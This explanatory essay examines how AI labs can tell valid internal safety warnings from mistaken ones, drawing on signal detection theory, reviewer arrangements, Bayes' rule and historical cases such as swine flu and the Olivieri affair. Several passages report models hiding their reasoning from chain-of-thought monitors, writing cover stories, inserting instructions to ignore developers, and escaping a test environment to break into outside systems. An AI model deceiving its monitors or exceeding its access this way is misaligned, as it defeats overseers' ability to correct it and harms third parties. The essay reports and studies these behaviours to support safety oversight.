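# How AI labs can tell valid internal safety warnings from mistaken ones

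## What an internal safety concern is, and what scientific heterodoxy can teach

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test each model for hazards before releasing it and often during training. Employees sometimes believe the tests have missed something. A safety concern is an employee's report that a model, or the way the lab tests or releases it, may cause serious harm. The lab has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether the employee is right.

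Suppose an engineer is checking a new model ten days before its release. The model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers, and the lab relies on automatic monitors that read this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. The engineer finds that in 14 of 400 coding tasks, the model took a shortcut that its written reasoning never mentions. She reports that the model is hiding part of its reasoning. Most of her colleagues read the same transcripts and disagree. They argue that models often leave out steps, which is different from concealing them.

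The engineer is invented, but real staff have reported much the same thing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two labs. Some said the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and the models unreleased, so outsiders can do little to check the claim.

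### What staff report

Most such concerns are about a model property, a lasting feature of the model itself. It may be a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. It may be a tendency to deceive, or to agree too readily with users, including those who are deluded or in danger (researchers call this sycophancy). The engineer is concerned that the people overseeing the model can no longer tell from its written reasoning what it is doing, which is called a loss of monitorability. A few employees have raised the possibility that a model is sentient, in which case the model itself might be harmed.

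The labs' documents cover these properties unevenly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four categories of severe risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Sycophancy and sentience are not among them. The middle of the three loss-of-control tiers describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring, so the engineer's finding would bear directly on that tier if it held up. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first with models used heavily inside the labs, where they could influence how their successors are trained.

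Complaints about law, pay or conduct are a different kind of thing, because they concern what people did. OpenAI (2026), in its Raising Concerns Policy of January that year, separates "Misconduct" (fraud, harassment, theft of documents and so on) from "AI Safety Concerns", which it defines as good-faith concerns that its technology could pose a risk of harm "to our customers, third parties or society". An investigator looking into misconduct can interview the people involved and decide whether someone broke a rule. With a model property there may be no culprit and no broken rule, only a disputed fact about a machine. (A concern about the model's own welfare has no obvious place in the definition.)

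Disagreements about strategy are harder to separate out. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the company referred concerns about its research roadmap and launches to the teams responsible for those subjects. An engineer's safety objection to a launch could therefore have gone back to the people running it. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, counted the new separate category for safety concerns among the major improvements in the 2026 version. That category still overlaps with misconduct, since an intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety rules counts as misconduct, while noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework (its own rules for severe risks) is listed as an example of a safety concern. Anthropic describes its equivalent as a policy for reporting noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2026 added a way for staff to ask informally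 about possible violations. A concern that a model is dangerous even though everybody followed the rules fits that policy less well.

### Good faith, observation and explanation

A lab that receives the engineer's report has to find out whether she is acting in good faith, whether her observation is real, and whether her explanation of it is right. People often treat these as a single question.

Good faith is the easiest to settle. OpenAI defines it as a reasonable belief that the concern needs further attention, and excludes only claims that the person knows to be false or misleading. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes protecting the staff of outside assessors, the independent organisations that a lab allows to examine its models, when they report "reasonably held concerns". Neither standard requires the person to be correct. A legitimate concern is one raised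 in good faith and with reasons that others can examine. The engineer's concern qualifies, even if it proves wrong, because she believes what she reports and has handed over the 14 transcripts.

Someone can test whether the observation is real by rerunning the 400 tasks, checking that the logging software did not cut the text short, and asking a colleague who has not heard the claim to mark which transcripts omit the shortcut.

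The explanation can stay open long after that. The model may have learned in training that mentioning shortcuts gets it penalised, or it may compress its reasoning for reasons unrelated to the monitors. A dispute of this kind arose in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed six incidents of model misbehaviour. In one of them, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries, which more or less settles what happened, but why such incidents happen was less clear. OpenAI attributed them to a combination of inadequate security controls and models that had advanced faster than it expected, while many security experts had been arguing that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. The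 cause matters because a lab should fix its controls if they are the problem, but may need to retrain the model if the problem lies in training.

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about which rule it triggers. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not deny it, but Fortune (2026) reported that experts were debating whether the episode met the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's risk policy, partly because the wording requires a model to find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels".

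People make recognisable mistakes when they treat the questions as one. Colleagues who respect the engineer may accept her theory because she is careful and sincere. Others who find the theory far-fetched may not bother to rerun the tasks. If the theory fails, a manager may conclude that she was making trouble, and so punish her for a concern that was legitimate but mistaken.

Whether the engineer's warning is valid also depends on exactly what she claimed, since a warning is valid if its factual claim is true and mistaken if it is false. The 14 confirmed transcripts nearly prove that the written reasoning omits steps the monitors need, but they do little to show that the model deceives its overseers on purpose. The lab may need only the first, weaker claim to make its decision, because a monitor that reads the chain of thought will miss the shortcut whether or not the model intends to deceive.

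### Four outcomes, and who decides between them

Whether the claim is true and whether the lab acts on it are separate matters, so there are four possible results.

| | The lab acts | The lab does not act |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true (valid warning) | Heeded warning: the lab has a chance to prevent the harm | Missed warning: the hazard remains |
| The claim is false (mistaken warning) | False alarm: the lab spends time, money or trust on a hazard that was not there | Correct dismissal: the lab carries on, and may still owe the employee an explanation |

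Missed warnings include those that nobody considered. Acting on a concern can mean anything from running extra tests over a weekend to cancelling a release, and a false alarm that takes up only a weekend is a small error. How many false alarms a lab should accept to avoid one missed warning depends on how harmful each error is and on how many of the concerns it receives are valid.

The lab will often not know whether a warning was valid, even afterwards. If it delays the release and retrains the model, and nothing goes wrong, the warning may have been valid or the model may have been harmless all along. If it ignores a valid warning and is lucky, the result looks the same as if it had correctly dismissed a mistaken one.

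Most decisions of this kind probably never reach a committee. OpenAI's policy describes safety concerns as "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels", so a manager or the team working on the model usually judges them first. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the employee can take it to the Compliance team, which reviews it with subject experts. Compliance may conclude that the appropriate people are already dealing with it, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Safety Advisory Group is an internal body that makes recommendations on how dangerous a model's abilities are and whether the safeguards suffice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a provision that lets employees ask for a summary of test results and of the group's recommendations, subject to limits for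 highly sensitive information.

The stated aim of the Compliance review is to determine whether the right decision makers are deciding, or have decided, on sufficient information. OpenAI specifies that this is not a formal investigation. The reviewers could therefore follow the policy and close the engineer's case without finding out whether the model hides its reasoning. A misconduct report, by contrast, gets a fact-finding stage and, in ordinary circumstances, an update within 30 days.

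OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) gives staff another route. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment to the safety and alignment teams, and an employee who wants an incident disclosed but is overruled can take it to senior leadership, as Fried and Sabin reported. The engineer could use this route too, although it is mainly for deciding what the company tells the public.

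### What the history of science is good for

The engineer is in a minority, and science has a long record of minorities who insisted that everyone else was wrong. A scientific heterodoxy is a position that most specialists in a field reject at the time, whether or not it is true. Examples include continental drift in the 1920s and cold fusion today.

This history is useful because we now know who was right in many of the old disputes. Letters, minutes and published replies survive, so a historian can often reconstruct who had seen the data, which test would have settled the matter and why nobody ran it. Labs have few disputes that are settled and documented this well. The history cannot provide the base rate, the share of all heterodox claims that are valid, because the cases people remember are a skewed sample.

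Survivorship bias can make dissenters seem right far more often than they are. Suppose specialists in a field reject 200 claims over a generation, and 10 later prove correct. Historians write up 9 of the 10 correct claims and 6 of the more colourful wrong ones. A reader of all 15 histories will find the dissenter vindicated in 60 per cent of them, when the true figure was 5 per cent. The bias can also work the other way, since some people who were right gave up early and left no trace, but most of the forgotten claims were probably wrong. Company accidents create a similar bias. After a disaster, investigators search the files for the memo that predicted it, but hardly anyone searches the files of a successful launch for memos that predicted a disaster.

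Hindsight also distorts how we read historical cases. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings. People who had heard an ending tended to rate it as more likely, given the evidence they had read, than people who had heard none. If the engineer's model later causes an accident, her 14 transcripts will look like clear proof, even though at the time they were 14 odd results in a week that may have produced hundreds. A fair reading of any historical case has to consider what people could see at the time, including the other warnings that turned out to be unfounded.

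### Where the comparison with science is weak

A majority within a lab is not a scientific consensus, because it may be thirty colleagues, few of whom have studied the question. The wider field may side with the dissenter. The engineer's general worry is not unorthodox. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company does not believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to scale responsibly at maximum speed. The engineer's colleagues dispute only her specific claim about this model.

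Labs also work in secret. A scientist with an unpopular result can usually publish it and let rivals try to repeat the experiment, but outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if the lab lets them or something leaks. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's AI agents on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history, after which the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The researchers could do this because the agents had written on a public website, whereas the engineer's transcripts are on a company server. Such secrecy is part of the background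 to the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which current and former lab employees signed and which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites in its discussion of whistleblower protection.

Scientists can also leave a question open for much longer than the engineer's lab can. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most geologists did not accept it until the 1960s. The lab has ten days to decide, and if it reaches no conclusion and releases the model on schedule, it has in effect decided against the engineer.

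Scientists also face financial pressure, through grants and careers, but the sums and the pressure are far greater at AI labs. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. A lab can also have a more respectable reason to keep going. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This argument can be used against almost any warning, which is a reason to be wary of it, but it does not always stop a lab from pausing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up.

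The last difference is that an AI model might tamper with the evidence about itself, which has no real counterpart in geology. In the same policy, Anthropic wants analysts to consider that AI systems may have manipulated key evidence, once those systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment. If the engineer is right, the clean transcripts that reassure her colleagues are weaker evidence than they think. But the same reasoning makes her claim very hard to refute, because she can read every clean transcript as better concealment. Many mistaken heterodoxies have lasted for years on arguments of that form. Her colleagues can fairly ask her to say in advance what result would change her mind, and she can ask the same of them.

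## The trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms

With a fixed amount of evidence, a lab can miss fewer valid warnings only by accepting more false alarms. Engineers worked out the mathematics of this trade-off in the 1940s and 1950s for radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. Psychologists then applied it to human judgement generally, under the name signal detection theory.

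### One reviewer and a threshold

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab receives 200 safety concerns a year, of which 10 are valid, a base rate of 5 per cent. A reviewer judges how convincing each concern is and passes on those above some threshold for the lab to examine further. Valid concerns tend to look more convincing than mistaken ones, but the two groups overlap. For example, an employee who notices a real hazard may have only a vague oddity in a log as evidence, while another may support a wrong theory with twenty pages of graphs.

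If the reviewer passes 80 per cent of the valid concerns and 20 per cent of the mistaken ones, the lab examines 8 of the 10 valid concerns and 38 of the 190 mistaken ones. It misses the other 2 valid concerns.

Managers may complain about the 38 mistaken concerns that get through. If the reviewer becomes stricter and passes only 5 per cent of mistaken concerns, that number falls to between 9 and 10, but the number of valid ones passed also falls, from 8 to about 5. After an accident, people are likely to complain instead that valid concerns were missed. If the reviewer then loosens the threshold until 95 per cent of valid concerns get through, about 92 mistaken ones will too. These figures assume that the scores for valid and mistaken concerns follow bell curves of the same width. Changing the threshold doesn't make the reviewer any better or worse at judging concerns.

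Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a reviewer receives 10 valid concerns and 190 mistaken ones. If someone reruns the tasks behind each concern before the reviewer reads it, the reviewer might pass 90 per cent of the valid concerns and 10 per cent of the mistaken ones, or 9 and 19 respectively. When people in a lab argue about whether the safety team is too alarmist or too complacent, they are usually arguing about the threshold for passing a concern. It may be more productive to ask how much time and computing power the reruns would take.

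### Adding a second reviewer

A lab can also change how many people judge each concern and how it combines their verdicts. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the standard economic analysis, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), examines how the arrangement of decision makers affects the whole organisation's errors. At one extreme is a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if each person in the chain approves it. At the other is a polyarchy, where any one of several people can approve a project alone, so another person can still consider a project that one has rejected.

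The table applies this to the 200 concerns, assuming every reviewer is as accurate as the first and judges independently. The fractions are averages over many years.

| A concern passes if | Valid concerns passed (of 10) | Mistaken concerns passed (of 190) | Share of passed concerns that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| the single reviewer approves | 8 | 38 | 17% |
| both of two reviewers approve | 6.4 | 7.6 | 46% |
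| either of two reviewers approves | 9.6 | 68.4 | 12% |
| at least two of three approve | 9.0 | 19.8 | 31% |

If both reviewers must approve a concern, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the valid concerns pass, along with 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the mistaken ones. If one approval is enough, a concern fails only when both reviewers reject it, so 96 per cent of the valid concerns and 36 per cent of the mistaken ones pass.

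Requiring a second reviewer's approval distinguishes valid concerns from mistaken ones better than making a single reviewer stricter, because the second person examines the evidence separately. Both approaches can limit the mistaken concerns that get through to 7.6, but with two reviewers 6.4 valid ones also get through, while a single stricter reviewer would pass fewer than 5.

The small committee in the last row of the table makes fewer errors of both kinds than the single reviewer. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended their analysis to committees, including how much agreement a committee should require and what the additional evaluations cost. The two-reviewer arrangements here also differ in how much extra reading they require. The second reviewer has to read only the 46 concerns that the first passed if both must approve, but the 154 that the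 first rejected if either can approve.

Hierarchy and polyarchy are easy to confuse here because the thing under review may be either the launch or the warning. If two offices must both approve a launch, either can stop it, so a warning needs to convince only one of them. This makes the arrangement a strict hierarchy for launches but a lenient polyarchy for warnings. A company can also create a strict hierarchy for warnings without intending to. If a concern has to persuade a manager, then a compliance officer, then an executive, and each is as accurate as the reviewer in the example, only 5.1 of the 10 valid concerns get through. OpenAI makes the first step less strict by letting staff go to Compliance if their manager is unconvinced.

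### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, but in most workplaces they are not. Suppose that the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise judges afresh. Requiring both approvals then passes 7.2 valid concerns and 22.8 mistaken ones, so it filters out far fewer mistakes than it would with independent reviewers. Letting either reviewer pass a concern passes 8.8 valid concerns and 53.2 mistaken ones, so it catches fewer valid concerns than it would with independent reviewers. If the second reviewer always repeats the first, both rules pass 8 valid concerns and 38 mistaken ones, the same as a single reviewer would.

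People can copy each other's judgments without meaning to. The engineer's colleagues have all read the same transcripts, and they may have learned from the same people what a harmless omission looks like. If twenty of them disagree with her, that may amount to only two or three independent opinions. A reviewer who has seen the first verdict also tends to agree with it. The lab can easily avoid some of this by collecting verdicts separately and giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as a fresh run of the tasks.

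Having one person choose all the reviewers may add to the problem. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A very capable person at the top of such a system does a lot of good. The study is not about safety reviews, but the same reasoning suggests that a lab where one executive picks every reviewer is taking a larger risk on that executive.

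### NASA and the two kinds of error

In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist Larry Heimann (1993) took a similar approach to a real organisation, studying NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Heimann's theory of reliability covered both kinds of error. It built on work by Martin Landau, who had argued that duplication in government is often useful, much as a backup part is in an aircraft.

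Counting both errors changes the case for duplication, because an extra office with the power to stop a launch makes it less likely that an unsafe shuttle will fly but more likely that a safe one will be grounded. The office can prevent an unsafe launch only if it takes part in the decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch.

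Heimann's 1997 book *Acceptable Risks* added a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its handling of new AIDS drugs. Both agencies faced pressure from politicians not to hold back valuable technology and from a public with little tolerance for accidents. The FDA's position shows why neither error can simply take priority, since patients can die if the agency approves a dangerous drug or delays a good one. AI labs face the same two pressures, but they feel the pressure to release sooner, because a delay costs money that month, while the harm from a missed warning may come much later and fall on other people.

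### What a reviewer's approval is worth

If a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of valid concerns passes one on, it is tempting to think the concern is about 80 per cent likely to be valid. In the example the true figure is 17 per cent, because mistaken concerns are so much more common to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the general calculation:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

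Before the review, there are 10 valid concerns and 190 mistaken ones, so the odds that a concern is valid are 1 to 19. The reviewer passes 80 per cent of valid concerns and 20 per cent of mistaken ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. An approval therefore multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 19, which is a 17 per cent chance that the concern is valid. A second independent approval multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 19, or 46 per cent. If the first reviewer rejects the concern instead, the original odds fall to a quarter, which leaves a chance of about 1.3 per cent that it is valid.

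The chance that an approved concern is valid depends heavily on the base rate. If only 2 of the 200 concerns were valid, the same reviewer's approval would raise that chance to about 4 per cent, and if 40 were valid, to 50 per cent. Two managers who agree about the reviewer's competence can therefore disagree about what an approval means if they have different estimates of how many concerns are valid.

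Engineers who study accidents reason in a similar way about precursors, the small failures that sometimes come before a large one. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell recommends combining a probabilistic analysis of the system with the signal's false positive and false negative rates, provided that the organisation has channels for communicating signals accurately and a way to filter them and react to the true ones. A lab that keeps no records of its past concerns will have to guess at both the base rate and the likelihood ratio.

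### How likely a concern must be before the lab acts

A probability of 17 per cent may be ample for one action and far too low for another. Let *p* be the probability that the concern is valid. Let *F* be the cost of acting when it is mistaken, and *M* the additional loss from failing to act when it is valid. If the lab acts, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

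*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed warning is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, which is lower than the 5 per cent base rate. A lab that followed the rule literally would act on all 200 concerns before anyone had read them.

This would be absurd if acting meant halting a release, but a lab has many possible actions. Each has its own costs, so the ratio of 1 to 50 cannot be right for all of them. The ratios below are also invented.

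| Action | *F* to *M* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the tasks behind the concern | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Restrict the model's use inside the lab for a week | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Delay the release by a month | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Cancel the release and retrain the model | 1 to 1 | 50% |

With two independent reviewers, the 200 concerns fall into three groups. Both reviewers reject 122, each of which has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being valid, enough to justify a rerun. They disagree on 64. In this example, one approval multiplies the odds by 4 and one rejection divides them by 4, so the chance returns to 5 per cent, which justifies the restriction as well as a rerun. Both approve 14, each of which has a 46 per cent chance of being valid, enough to justify a delay. None of the 200 yet justifies cancelling the release, but if another independent test as good as a reviewer supported one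 of those 14, its chance of being valid would rise to 77 per cent.

The lab should compare each action with the next less disruptive one, as well as with doing nothing. If restricting the model already prevents most of the harm, only the remaining harm can justify a cancellation.

The choice between requiring both approvals and accepting either also depends on the 64 disagreements, since the two rules treat all other concerns the same way. With 5 per cent of these disputed concerns valid, they are worth acting on when a missed warning does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. If it does 50 times as much, accepting either approval leads to total yearly harm equal to that of 88 false alarms, compared with 188 for requiring both. If it does 5 times as much, requiring both is better, with a total of 26 compared with 70. Neither rule is best in general, so a lab could sensibly accept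 either approval for a rerun or a restriction and require both for a cancellation.

Testing concerns can be worthwhile even when the lab would otherwise act on all of them. Suppose a missed warning is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. Acting on all 200 concerns produces 190 false alarms. If one reviewer screens the concerns first and the lab acts only on those that pass, the total harm, including missed warnings, is equivalent to 138 false alarms. Screening is therefore worthwhile if the burden of reviewing each concern is less than about a quarter of that of a false alarm.

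People applying the rule may distort it by counting only their own losses. If a missed warning would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the lab would bear only a tenth of that harm and the public the rest, the lab may treat a missed warning as only five times as bad. Its threshold for acting on a warning would then rise from 2 to 17 per cent.

The other distortion comes from very large estimates of *M*. An employee who believes a model could cause a catastrophe can set *M* at a million times *F*, and then almost any probability is high enough to justify acting. Multiplying small probabilities by enormous harms is not always a mistake, but a rule that approves every drastic action doesn't help a lab choose between concerns. Reasoning this way also tends to understate *F*. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who studied decades of public health scares, notes that besides the money spent,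 acting on a false warning frightens people for nothing and leaves regulators less credible and less able to deal with the next risk. Staff may likewise take the next concern less seriously after a lab halts a release over nothing.

### A real false alarm, with real costs

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes the decision and gives enough figures to apply the rule to it.

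Officials compared the $135 million with the cost of earlier pandemics, $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. With the $135 million as *F* and the pandemic costs as *M*, the thresholds are 1.9 and 3.3 per cent. These are slightly too low, since vaccination would not have prevented the whole loss. Even so, a modest chance of a pandemic would have justified the programme, and Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight it is far from obvious that the decision was wrong.

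The officials' estimate of *F* left out the harm the vaccine itself might cause. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the programme stopped after about 40 million vaccinations. Settlements and legal costs then roughly equalled the $100 million or so that the federal health department had spent on the programme.

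One member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have kept much of the protection without injecting anyone for a disease that might not arrive. According to some experts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. That was a serious objection, as the 1957 outbreak had spread faster than the vaccine. But the minutes record no real discussion of stockpiling by the full committee, and the choice that reached the president was mostly about how to vaccinate everybody.

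### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle holds that regulators should act against a serious possible harm before the science is certain. Its critics say that it produces many needless rules. In response to this dispute, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had put forward as false alarms and accepted only four as real, including swine flu. Their study appeared in 2013 in the second volume of "Late lessons from early warnings", a European Environment Agency series that mostly covers missed warnings. It updates *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

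The researchers looked for cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and reports that complained of exaggerated scares. The researchers then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies or, if there were no such reviews, against national reviews and journal articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

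They sorted the cases as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting on the risk would create, or had created, another one | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

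The result is more striking because people trying to show that regulators overreact had drawn up most of the list, and it still contained 28 real risks, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. But the list can't show how often regulators overreact. Measuring that would require a sample of precautionary rules in general, including little-known ones.

The main published criticism is about how the 2007 study sorted its cases rather than how it chose them. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of checking the record but argued that the study used questionable criteria to call uncertain risks "real", including treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proof of cause. Cox wrote that such criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why the researchers found so few false alarms.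 The study's published list gives this some support, since it counts monosodium glutamate as a real risk although the FDA classes the flavouring as generally recognised as safe.

The number of false alarms also depends on the burden of proof, because undecided cases, the largest group, are not counted as false alarms. If half of them turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on all of those, the total would rise from 4 to 20. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their full list so that others could try.

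Their count also leaves out mistaken warnings that regulators ignored. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is among the 11 cases where regulators never acted, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Anyone estimating how many warnings are valid would have to count this claim as mistaken.

Signal detection theory suggests a further reason for caution. An organisation that demands strong evidence before acting on a warning will have few false alarms and many missed warnings, however good the warnings it receives. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators have concentrated on avoiding false alarms, and they describe how court challenges and cost-benefit requirements slow regulation down. The four false alarms may therefore be evidence that regulators demanded strong evidence before acting. That would support a somewhat lower threshold, but a lab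 that lowered its own should expect more false alarms than the regulators had.

Mazur's own research used a better sample for estimating how often warnings are valid. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, explains that Mazur drew on a 1977 book by the researcher Edward Lawless for 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. Lawless listed the cases before the outcome of many of them was clear, so hindsight had less influence on his selection. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Even this proportion is not a base rate for concerns inside a company, since a warning has to get past many sceptics before it becomes a national controversy.

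Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished the two groups. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more often valid when they appeared on their own than when many other scares were already in the news. With only 31 cases, these are weak clues, and the warning about DDT in Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had neither advantage. The engineer's warning has the first, because she found something odd during her normal research. It would have the second only if her lab had not just had an incident that set everyone looking for hidden reasoning. The effort people put into publicising a warning was unrelated to whether it was valid.

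## Whether employees raise concerns at all

The calculations so far began with 200 concerns that had already reached a reviewer, but employees first have to decide whether to report anything. Suppose fear stops half of those who would otherwise come forward, and is equally likely to stop people with valid and mistaken concerns. The lab then receives 100 concerns, 5 of them valid, and the reviewer who passes 80 per cent of valid concerns passes 4 of those. Even a perfect reviewer could catch only 5 of the original 10 valid concerns.

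The lab's managers may not notice that employees are keeping concerns to themselves. The lab receives 10 concerns whether 20 people see something worrying and half of them speak up, or 100 people see something and a tenth of them do. To tell these situations apart, managers need information from outside the reporting system, such as an anonymous survey asking staff whether they saw a hazard in the past year and whether they told anyone.

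### Fear and futility

Let *p* be the chance, in the employee's own view, that she is right, and *h* the chance that the lab will act if she is. Let *V* be the value she places on preventing the harm, and *C* the cost to herself of speaking. She has reason to speak when:

*p* × *h* × *V* > *C*

If she thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of being right and a 20 per cent chance of being heeded if she is, she has a 2 per cent chance of preventing the harm. She must weigh that against the near certainty of some awkward meetings. Halving *h* discourages her as much as doubling *C*, so staff can stay silent even at a lab that never punishes anyone, if the lab never changes a decision in response to their concerns.

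Surveys of American federal employees suggest that the belief that reporting is futile deters them at least as much as fear of reprisal. In 1980 and 1983 the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears federal employees' appeals, asked thousands of them whether they had recently seen waste or illegal conduct at work. About 70 per cent of those who had seen it had not reported it. The most common reason in both years was a belief that nobody would do anything. Fear of reprisal came second, but the share of non-reporters who cited it rose from about a fifth in 1980 to 37 per cent in 1983, although Congress had outlawed such reprisals in 1978.

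The consequences people fear are often social. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85 per cent of whom had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. More of them mentioned fear of being labelled a troublemaker or complainer than fear of punishment. The engineer with the 14 transcripts may likewise worry less about losing her job than about her colleagues thinking she is bad at reading transcripts.

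Fear discourages some frivolous complaints, but it also discourages employees who are less confident or have more to lose. Someone whose visa depends on the job risks more by speaking up (a higher *C*) than a colleague with savings, and is no less likely to be right.

### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, treated people with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. The regular transfusions they need gradually overload the body with iron. Patients taking deferoxamine, the standard drug for removing the iron, had to pump it under the skin for hours on most nights. An alternative, deferiprone, came as a tablet. In 1993 Olivieri and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract with deferiprone's manufacturer, Apotex, for a trial comparing the two drugs. A confidentiality clause let Apotex control the release of trial data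 until a year after the trial ended.

The early results were good, and Olivieri published them in 1995. Then iron began to build up again in some patients, and she concluded that the drug was losing its effect. Apotex disputed her reading of the data. The hospital's research ethics board told her to revise the patients' consent forms to mention the risk. In May 1996 Apotex ended the Toronto trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else without its permission. She told the patients anyway. In early 1997 she found signs of a more serious problem, worsening liver scarring, and Apotex repeated its legal threats.

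The hospital gave Olivieri little effective legal support. Meanwhile, the University of Toronto, with which the hospital was affiliated, was discussing a very large donation from Apotex. A review commissioned by the hospital criticised Olivieri's handling of the liver finding, and in January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of her clinical programme. It restored much of her position within weeks, after prominent scientists from abroad intervened. Koren sent anonymous letters disparaging her and her supporters, and denied sending them until DNA tests identified him.

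The Canadian Association of University Teachers then commissioned an inquiry by three academics, Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie. They reported in 2001 that Olivieri had acted ethically, that Apotex's threats were improper, and that the hospital and university had failed to defend her. Ontario's medical regulator also cleared her that year, so the case for her conduct doesn't rest only on an inquiry commissioned by an association that might be expected to side with an academic.

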